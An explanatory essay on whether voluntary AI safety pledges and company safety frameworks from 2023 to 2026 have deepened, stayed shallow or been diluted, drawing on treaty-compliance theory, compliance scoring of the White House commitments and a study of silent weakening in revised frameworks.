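# Do shallow voluntary AI safety pledges deepen over time?

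## What a shallow pledge is, and what deepening would mean

Voluntary AI safety pledges are public promises by companies that build AI to test their systems for serious dangers, guard against the dangers they find, and report what they do, where no law requires it. Governments brokered the first prominent ones in 2023. Most asked the leading signatories to do little beyond what they were already doing. Some scholars and officials expect the pledges to become more demanding through repeated revision. Others expect them to stay as they are, weaken, or take the place of law.

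On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Samsung, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Each promised to publish, before the next summit in Paris in February 2025, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks from its most capable models. Under the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company sets its own thresholds, meaning the points at which a risk becomes intolerable unless safeguards reduce it. In the strongest clause, the signatories commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below those thresholds. How often that clause would prevent development or deployment depends on where each company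 sets its thresholds. The signatories may also change their approach later, provided they explain the change in public.

### Depth, breadth and compliance

The depth of a pledge is how much it requires of signatories beyond what they would have done without it. Breadth is how many actors have signed and how varied they are. Compliance is whether signatories do what they pledged. A shallow pledge is one with little depth, so signatories can comply with it fully while changing almost nothing about what they do.

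The Seoul pledge is broad, and four more companies joined after the summit. Its depth differs from one signatory to the next. Anthropic had published a document of the required kind in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, so the promise to publish one required very little new work from it, while a company without such a document had to do substantial work. Depth also depends on scope. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the first companies to sign the White House commitments of July 2023 made promises about models more powerful overall than any then on the market. Those promises therefore did not cover the companies' existing products.

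A developer can keep a safety pledge without changing what it does. Suppose it already spends four weeks testing each new model for its usefulness to weapon makers, and then pledges to spend at least two. It will keep that pledge every year, and an auditor will confirm this, but its testing will be the same as before. Suppose a second developer, also starting from four weeks, promises ten and manages seven. It has broken its pledge but added three weeks of testing. Ranking the two by compliance would wrongly put the first developer ahead.

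The argument comes from the study of treaties. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, were replying to scholars they called the managerial school. These scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it, and had concluded that consultation and technical help were the way to get further cooperation. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether a 75 percent cut in rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She counts mistakes at fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, finds about the same number, and decides that rehearsals are useless. But she has not checked whether her own orchestras switched to easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and they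 seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

A small model of trade shows why harder music needs more rehearsal. Two countries each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. Each gains from the other's cut, but each would gain more, for a while, by quietly raising its own tariff again. Write *C* for what a country gains per period when both keep the treaty, and *D* for what it gains in the period when it alone cheats, both measured against having no treaty. If the response to cheating is a permanent return to high tariffs, keeping the treaty pays only while

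*D* − *C* ≤ *C* × δ / (1 − δ),

where δ is the weight a country gives to the next period relative to the present one. Downs and colleagues set δ at 0.95, so the one-off prize for cheating can be at most nineteen times the regular gain. The prize grows faster than the gain as the cuts get larger. In their example the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to hold a 5 percent cut in place, while the deepest cut that even permanent punishment can support is 37.19 percent. The decimals depend on assumptions about what each country values. The general result, that deeper agreements need stronger penalties, follows whenever the temptation to cheat outgrows the benefit of the deal.

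Their historical evidence is selective but fits their argument. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The great powers' 1920s Washington naval treaty went much further, and its signatories violated it more than any other arms agreement. Tanker owners exceeded the legal limits on oil discharges for more than two decades. They then complied almost perfectly with a costlier rule on ship equipment once ports could detain violating ships, which cost owners about $20,000 a day in lost business. When trading states agreed on deeper liberalisation in the 1990s, they made retaliation against violators almost automatic.

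Pledges could still deepen without penalties. Downs and colleagues acknowledged that new technology, changed prices or changed ideas can reduce the temptation to cheat, and they thought such shifts had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. If safeguards for AI models became much cheaper, companies might accept stricter ones even if nobody threatened to penalize them.

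Depth is hard to measure in practice because no one can observe what a signatory would have done without the pledge. The 1996 paper proposed estimating this from either the state of affairs at signing or the trend before it. For AI companies, the two can give opposite answers. If a developer was already doubling its testing effort every year and keeps doing so after signing, its pledge will seem to have had a large effect by the first measure and none by the second.

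### What a safety framework contains

The Seoul signatories promised to publish what is usually called a safety framework, a developer's policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it will do at given danger thresholds. Companies use their own titles, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The evaluation organisation METR compared the twelve frameworks that existed at the time in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and most share a basic structure.

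A typical framework starts with danger thresholds, which nine of the twelve companies had defined. One of Anthropic's was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluations then test whether a model has reached the threshold. Seven companies committed to drawing out a model's full abilities during these tests, for instance by using a version trained not to refuse dangerous requests, since a refusal can hide what the model is able to do. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards. Some use filters, monitoring and access limits to restrict what users can get from it, and all twelve frameworks included such measures. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters.

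Finally, nine companies had set conditions for holding back a release, and eight for stopping development. These conditions vary a good deal in depth. Microsoft said it would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI's framework is also among the nine, but it leaves the final decision on release to the chief executive or a delegate, who may accept whatever risk remains. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical conditions, including that a model should be dishonest less than half the time on a particular honesty test.

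### Deepening, ossification and dilution

A pledge deepens when it requires more over time. It ossifies when its requirements stay the same while the risks it addresses grow. It is diluted when revision, reinterpretation or neglect leads it to require less. A ratchet is an arrangement that makes commitments easier for signatories to raise than to lower. The Seoul pledge is not a ratchet, because a company has to publish an update with reasons whether it wants to loosen its framework or tighten it.

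Classifying the changes to a pledge's text makes dilution easier to see. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how frameworks differ between versions, treats a change as material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company must disclose, or what follows from a result. Turning "must" into "may" counts, as does moving a promise into a list of non-binding recommendations. OpenAI's April 2025 revision changed what follows from a result. Fortune (2025) reported that the company, which had earlier ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, would now consider releasing one of "critical" risk if a rival had already released something similar.

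A pledge can deepen in its text, in the company's practice, or in its legal force. A company's practice can become more demanding while the document stays the same, and a legislature can make a promise legally binding without making its terms stricter. The three can also move in different directions at the same time, as they did in 2026.

Anthropic's revision of February 2026 is the clearest case of a pledge losing its most striking promise while daily practice held or improved and the legal standing of such documents rose. The company had previously promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which readers took as a promise to pause if necessary. The new version dropped that promise. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund also found that the company had lowered none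 of its existing safeguards and had added regular public reports on the overall risk from its models. Meanwhile, frameworks of the type Anthropic pioneered had become a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union.

Williams and Freund gave two reasons for limited concern about the loss of Anthropic's promise to pause. They had already thought the company unlikely to pause, and the promise was conditional, since a footnote in the old policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. On the strict definition, a promise that would not have changed conduct had little depth to lose, but this one may have had some, because breaking it would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, and that prospect could have changed the company's decision when it came. Dropping the promise removed most of that deterrent.

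OpenAI's practice moved the other way in the second half of 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how the company was slowing its work to strengthen monitoring and security, after a security breach involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face and early signs that OpenAI's coming model Astra had dangerous hacking abilities. The new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month later, the written rules still lagged behind the company's practice. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

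The law increasingly applies to a document separate from a company's voluntary policy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, and kept its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also leaves legal duties to other documents. A company can then weaken its voluntary policy without changing its legal obligations. Across the industry, Zhu found that 75 percent of the changes traced between versions weakened or removed a commitment, even as California and the European Union gave such frameworks legal force.

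### Why standing still can mean falling behind

Another of xAI's conditions for release was that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry on an internal test. If models improved until each answer that slipped through was ten times as useful to someone making a weapon, and the same number of people asked, the expected harm at that limit would be ten times as high. xAI would have to tighten the limit to 1 in 200 to keep the expected harm the same. A developer that kept its original promise would be accepting a risk that it would have refused when it made the promise.

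A pledge can also become shallower without changing, when ordinary practice catches up with it. Once every serious developer routinely tests its models for weapons knowledge to satisfy insurers or large customers, a promise to do so adds nothing.

Frameworks built on thresholds are meant to keep up with rising capability, since the same text can require stronger safeguards for a more capable model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The Critical level was hypothetical when OpenAI wrote the 2025 version. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra as the first model to reach it, because with the right tools Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding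 each step. The requirement for stronger safeguards took effect without a new pledge. This only works for dangers the drafters foresaw and levels they described in advance, and the company can still rewrite the upper levels as a model approaches them.

### Stepping stone or resting place

There is a good argument that shallow pledges lead to deeper ones. An easy first promise gets companies to hire testers, write down thresholds and discover which safeguards work, which makes the next promise easier to make. Anthropic counts this pressure on its own staff as a past success of its policy. Legislators then have something to copy, and a law that binds every developer keeps careful companies from being at a disadvantage to their rivals. In January 2025, *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* suggested that governments might fold the voluntary frameworks into regulation, citing the draft European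 code of practice. Within a year, California had passed a law requiring large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The forecast was right that the frameworks would gain legal force, but it is less clear that their content became more demanding, since each company still writes much of its own framework.

The opposing view starts from competition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut. When one laboratory relaxes its standards, the others have a commercial reason to follow, and they are free to do so because each can revise its commitments alone. In the treaty model, companies sign and keep shallow pledges because they would gain little by breaking them, but this stops being true at exactly the depth where the pledges would begin to matter. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its 2026 revision,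 writing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

A record of kept promises cannot show which account is right, because both predict that companies will keep promises that are easy to keep. The accounts differ on what happens when keeping a promise would mean delaying a release or losing a lead over rivals. On the stepping-stone account, earlier rounds of pledges will by then have made that sacrifice smaller, or a law will have imposed it on every company, while on the other account the company will revise its promise.

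## The pledges governments brokered, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. They promised to let their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information on risks with other companies and governments, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four covered ways to recognise AI-made images and sound, public reports on what models can and cannot do, research on harms to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

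The White House widened the pledge between the first two rounds. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than anything on the market, so a company that trailed the leaders could have released a better model every year without the pledge applying to any of them. The September version, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, applied to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so it covered every new signatory's next flagship model.

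Neither version contained danger thresholds, conditions for stopping work or penalties, and nobody set up a way to check what the companies did. The signatories said they would keep to the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. President Trump later revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

### What the signatories had done by the end of 2024

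Jennifer Wang and three colleagues carried out the first comprehensive check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each excerpted from the pledge, and looked for evidence in what the 16 companies had published about themselves by 31 December 2024. They did not count leaks, press reports or outside analyses. Two of them independently scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6 percent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Vague wording in the pledge caused much of the disagreement.

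The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Model-weight security had the lowest average of the eight commitments, at 17 percent, with eleven companies scoring zero. (One passage of the paper gives 22.9 percent, but the individual scores fit the lower figure.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Labelling AI-made images and sound had the highest average, 92 percent, but many companies got credit because they made no models that produce them. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they have to do anyway to sell them.

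Earlier signatories scored higher, averaging 69 percent in the July 2023 group and 45 percent in the September group. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers doubted that extra time explained the gap and suspected that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the correlation reflects who chose to sign first and is not evidence that companies improve the longer they are in a pledge. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes guidance on carrying out such commitments, also scored higher, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies.

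Scoring public documents can understate what companies do. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required signatories to publish anything. A company that monitors its staff for signs of theft of model weights may keep the details secret because publishing them would help a thief, and it then scores zero despite having a programme. Companies may also not be allowed to reveal what they have told a government. In other cases the scoring was lenient. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

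One set of scores also cannot show whether the pledge was deepening in practice. A company at 60 percent in December 2024 might have doubled its score since signing, or it might have started at 60 and done nothing new. The nearest thing to an earlier measurement is an *MIT Technology Review* article from the pledge's first anniversary, which asked the seven original signatories what they had done and got answers from six. They showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarking than on information sharing, which roughly matches the later scores, but the article did not score the companies, so the change cannot be calculated. Wang and the other researchers recommended that signatories report six months after making a pledge, in particular on whether they had acted differently because of it. Such reports would be evidence of depth, but the 2023 pledge did not require them.

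### Seoul and the promise to publish

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 clearly required more. In the text that AGORA archived, the signatories reaffirm, in a single paragraph, practices that match the eight White House commitments almost item by item, and then take on new duties. They had to set risk thresholds, explain how they chose them, give examples of situations they would find intolerable, and monitor how close their models were to those thresholds. They also promised to halt if they could not keep risks below the thresholds, and to assign staff and resources to the work. They could withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk or reveal too much of commercial value, but they still had to share it with trusted parties such as their home governments.

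Outside checking stayed optional. Risk assessments were to consider external evaluations "as appropriate", and companies had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders helped assess their risks and whether they followed their frameworks. A company could meet the second requirement by stating that it involved no outsiders.

Not all signatories kept the promise to publish a framework on time. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, reported that the commitments had 20 signatories by April 2025, two months after the deadline. METR's comparison of frameworks, also made after the deadline, covered twelve. Unless METR overlooked some, at least eight signatories had missed the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published their first versions before the Seoul summit opened. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in February 2025, the month of the deadline, which suggests that it had some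 effect on them.

The missing frameworks are some evidence against the view that companies reliably keep shallow promises, since writing a policy document is much easier than delaying a model. The duties in the pledge apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones available, so a signatory without such a model may have seen little point in writing a framework, although the promise to publish one made no exception for it.

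In December 2024, Chinese developers made their own safety commitments through a national industry alliance. Wilhelm saw the Seoul promises reflected in them and took this as a sign of a developing consensus on standards. The Chinese pledge therefore did more to broaden participation in a country where only a few companies had signed at Seoul than to deepen the commitments.

Speakers at the Paris summit of February 2025 emphasised the benefits of AI over its risks, according to Wilhelm, although the summit was the natural moment for governments to review the new frameworks and ask for more. Wilhelm also reports that some civil society groups were disappointed and that the future of the Seoul goals became uncertain. Companies made no stricter safety commitments in Paris. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, their new promises concerned data on how people use AI and tests in more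 languages, which added nothing to the Seoul requirements on severe risks.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (by then part of SpaceX) signed a new voluntary pledge. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general.

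The companies agreed to four steps:

- They will run internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
- They will empower an internal team to make sure these controls work.
- They will have an independent external auditor assess the controls.
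- They will set up a committee of the board of directors to evaluate the reports of the internal and external reviewers.

The auditor and the board committee were not part of the Seoul commitments. An auditor who examines whether controls work is a stricter check than the outside evaluations that Seoul left to each company's judgement. But none of the four steps includes a danger threshold, a condition for halting or a duty to publish the auditor's findings. A company that followed only the accord could therefore keep developing a model whatever its auditor reported, though all six companies had also joined the Seoul commitments and on paper owe both sets of promises.

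The accord may have changed little at the start. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, one of the signatories, pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the accord, according to the reports collected by Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, reported that the dinner took place only the week before the signing. Because one company drafted the accord and five others accepted it within days, it is unlikely to contain much that any of them finds burdensome. Even so, Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting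 and did not sign.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it, as Duball pointed out in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was a start and would not be the only thing the companies did. The text also leaves open the possibility that lawmakers might one day write the steps into law.

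### What followed the signing

The administration assigned the follow-up to a task force that it calls the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI, ending in mid-February 2027. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that Clayton and the National Cyber Director would lead a working group on the accord, and that another member would build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other incidents. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification. They discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting.

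On 3 December the six companies and the task force agreed on dates, which the September text lacked. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire its external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the companies must draft roadmaps for cybersecurity and biosecurity by the same day. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

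This is a real but modest deepening. The same signatories returned to the same pledge after nine weeks and accepted terms that an outsider can check, at least in part. For example, on 1 January a reporter can ask Nvidia for the name of its auditor. The December terms do not go much further. They set no date by which the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could sign a contract on 30 December for a narrow review of one control, receive the report two years later, and still have met the deadline. The minimum standards are internal, so each company can decide how demanding they are.

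Accounts differ on whether the dates are binding. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, says they are, but also writes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan describes the pledges as still voluntary, which fits better, since no penalty has been announced.

The deal also leaves the choice of auditor open. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the auditors (Desai 2026, *Schellman CEO*). She has a commercial interest in the answer, since Schellman sells accredited AI audits. But the question is fair, because an auditor whom the company selects and pays, and whose competence nobody else has certified, may have reasons to be lenient.

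### Two further pledges in late 2026

Nine governments and nine companies signed another pledge in Paris on 9 November 2026. The governments included Britain, France, Canada and Japan, but not the United States or China. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use.

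The shutdown clause reaches further into the development process than anything in the September accord. Unlike the Seoul halting clause, it requires a company to be able to stop a model but does not specify when it must do so. The clause on outside evaluation is weaker. Developers will support independent evaluators where appropriate and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company carry on as before. The signatories also recognise the value of better arrangements for incident reporting and agree to explore whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration lists the Seoul commitments among the efforts it builds on but does not mention the summits of February 2025 and February 2026.

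In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements that grew out of a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a conference organisation focused on British–American relations, drafted them. Developers promise to make AI "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep it under human control. LaCasse found it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. They are so general that it would be hard for a company to break them or for an outsider to prove that it had.

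| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 | Paris Declaration, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7 companies, later 16 | 16 companies, later 20 | 6 companies | 9 companies, 9 governments |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming | Risk assessment before deployment and, as appropriate, during training | Monitoring in training and deployment | Common evaluation framework, still to be built |
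| Thresholds | None | Each company sets its own | None | None |
| Halting | None | If safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | None | Ability to shut models down, no stated trigger |
| Outside audit | Red-teaming only | Optional | Independent auditor | Support for evaluators "where appropriate" |
| Reporting | Public, on capabilities, limits and safety tests | Public framework, with exceptions for risk and trade secrets | To a board committee | Public, on capabilities, limits and known risks |
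| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None at first; since December, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Penalty | None | None | None announced | None |

The strongest halting clause in the series dates from 2024. Requirements for outside checking have grown since 2023, but unevenly. The two 2026 pledges in the table have largely different signatories. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord, which includes an external auditor, but not the Paris Declaration, which includes shutdown mechanisms. Microsoft signed the declaration but not the accord. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. When several pledges are available, a company can decline one that contains a requirement it dislikes and still be listed as a signatory of another.

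## How developers have revised their own safety frameworks

Most of the detailed promises are in developers' own safety frameworks, which each company can rewrite alone, unlike the Seoul commitments. By July 2026, seven of the twelve developers with a framework had issued at least one new version. Zhu compared the old and new versions commitment by commitment to find out how the promises had changed and whether the developers had told readers about it.

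### Tracing the changes

Zhu collected the public versions of all twelve frameworks and whatever the developers had published about their revisions, such as changelogs and announcements. This gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, and the main results come from twelve of those pairs. Five of the other seven were Anthropic revisions that the company had published as redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit. The main results therefore omit some changes that weakened Anthropic's framework and some that strengthened it. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one of its security standards had to stop. In April 2026 it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body outside the board, request external reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

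Zhu counted as a commitment any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may", and matched each one in the older version to the passage in the newer version that covered the same thing. For example, Google DeepMind had written that its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" through red-teaming, but the next version said they "may be updated if deemed necessary". Zhu recorded this as a weakening. New wording with the same force did not count as a material change. A commitment that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weaker, and one with no counterpart in the older version counted as an addition. The twelve pairs of versions produced 710 rows.

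Anthropic's Claude models did much of the first round of coding under Zhu's written rules. Zhu then settled the doubtful rows, and further runs of Claude checked the results. No second person coded anything independently. The repeat runs agreed closely on whether a change was material and on its direction, but less well on whether the developer had announced it. This agreement shows that the rules are clear enough to be applied consistently, but it cannot reveal an error that all the coders share. Every model used was made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study, and applied rules written by Zhu, whose own hypothesis was being tested.

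### Weakenings and additions

Developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of them (75 percent) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. A relocated commitment remains only in a companion document or a list of recommendations. The share falls to 70 percent without the changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment, and to 67 percent without Anthropic, the company with the most effect on the figure.

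That figure is a share of changes. Of the 536 commitments in the older versions, developers weakened, removed or relocated 43 percent, strengthened 14 percent, and left 43 percent materially the same.

The 75 percent figure also excludes new commitments, because they have no earlier version to compare with. Zhu's counts for each revision follow.

| New version | Commitments in old version | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added |
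|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 73 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| xAI second draft, February 2025 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 41 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| xAI, August 2025 | 42 | 17 | 10 | 7 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 33 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| xAI, December 2025 | 43 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 40 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 69 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
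| Meta 2, April 2026 | 49 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 39 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
| xAI, June 2026 | 48 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 17 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| Total | 536 | 230 | 77 | 173 |

(The weakened and strengthened columns add up to 307 and not 306, because Zhu's tallies for Google DeepMind 3.0 differ by one.)

The 250 additions and strengthenings outnumber the 230 weakenings, but only because of Meta's 2026 revision. Without it, weakenings lead by 219 to 180. The count of additions for Naver is also too high, because only an English summary of its 2024 framework is public.

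In the six revisions before 2026, weakenings outnumbered strengthenings and additions by 113 to 84. In the six from 2026, strengthenings and additions outnumbered weakenings by 166 to 117. Without Meta, though, weakenings would still lead by 106 to 96. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 is the other clear exception to the pattern of weakening, with 21 strengthenings and additions and six weakenings. Meta and Google DeepMind, which made these revisions in the same month, show that a developer can revise its framework without weakening most of what it changes.

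Whether an added commitment makes up for a removed one depends on what each does. In the revision that added 57 commitments, Meta also changed its rule for models it rates as "high" risk. Under the old rule, Meta would not release such a model and would work on mitigations to reduce the risk to moderate. Under the new rule, Meta may deploy the model if there is strong evidence that the mitigations achieve this and withstand deliberate attack. The evidence requirement makes the rule stricter in one respect, so the change does not simply weaken it. But if the rule did turn out to be weaker overall, 57 new promises about testing procedures would not make up for the lost ban on release, because testing only measures how dangerous a model is and does not prevent its release.

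A new commitment can offset a dropped one if it serves the same purpose. Until 2026, Anthropic had to assess a model comprehensively if it was notably more capable than the last one (equivalent to four times the effective computing power) or if six months of other improvements had accumulated. Version 3.0 of its framework dropped this trigger and introduced risk reports every three to six months. The two work about equally well when progress is slow and steady, but the old trigger would work better if a model leapt ahead a month after a report, because it would require an assessment at once. Anthropic also allows for updates between reports, which may partly make up for this.

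Zhu's counts also treat a new promise to do what the company already does as equal to one that would delay a profitable release.

### Thresholds that lost their numbers

Zhu found 69 material changes to triggers and thresholds, several of which removed a specific figure. Google DeepMind had set one danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 pace. Version 3.0 of its framework kept "substantially accelerating" but compared the pace with "historical rates" and gave no figure. Naver dropped a rule requiring an early review when a system's performance had increased sixfold. In June 2026, xAI dropped its condition that a model be dishonest less than half the time on an honesty test and replaced it with a general standard for acceptable risk.

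A numerical threshold lets outsiders check a developer's judgement. If the pace of AI progress had doubled, economists could measure the change themselves and argue that Google DeepMind had passed its threshold. Without the figure, the company decides what "substantially" means.

The most troubling case also involves xAI, whose draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyberattack tests. The final framework, published the next month, omitted the thresholds. This sequence does not prove that the test results led xAI to remove them, but xAI has not explained the revision.

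Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn mainly from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave low marks to vague or optional language. The median score was 18 percent:

- Anthropic scored 34 percent and OpenAI 33.
- G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates that SaferAI had helped to write its framework, scored 24. Meta scored 21 and Google DeepMind 20.
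- Microsoft and Amazon scored 18, and xAI and Nvidia 16.
- Magic scored 11, Naver 10 and Cohere 8.

Low scores were to be expected, because the criteria describe practices that older industries took decades to develop. But a hypothetical company that adopted the best provision any of the twelve had written on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Technical difficulty alone cannot explain that gap, because each of those provisions already exists in some company's framework. However, the scores measure only whether a framework describes a process, not how good the process is.

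Two companies revised their frameworks during the study. xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards with a statement that it "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it may do so. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and a list of the evidence it would monitor after release with "post-market monitoring". Scores fell on the affected criteria. Zhu's study partly confirms these findings but is not independent of them, because Zhu used some of the same passages to develop the coding rules.

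Both studies also found that developers had dropped promises to look for unfamiliar dangers. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk. When Stelling and colleagues later assessed twelve frameworks, nine scored zero on looking for unknown risks and none scored above 10 percent. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic then removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards but had no firm threshold yet. These losses matter more than their share of the count suggests, because thresholds cover only dangers that have already been identified.

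### What developers told their readers

For each material change, Zhu asked what someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would have learned. A change is announced if the reader would know that this commitment, or the class it belongs to, had moved in this direction. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment or its class but not the direction or substance. Otherwise it is silent. With *A*, *P* and *S* for the numbers of changes in each group and *M* for their total, the silent revision rate is

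strict: (*S* + *P*) / *M*  lenient: *S* / *M*.

Eight of the revisions came with a published account of what had changed. Of the 392 changes in those revisions, developers acknowledged 140, partly acknowledged 134 and did not mention 118. The share of silent changes is therefore 64 percent if partly acknowledged changes count as silent, and 30 percent if they do not. Zhu left out xAI's 88 changes because the company published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting those changes as silent would raise the two figures to 71 and 43 percent.

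The strict rate is more stable than the lenient rate. When Zhu re-examined the rows on which the coders disagreed, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 percent, while the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 percent. But the strict rate is 49 percent when counted by section of the document rather than by commitment.

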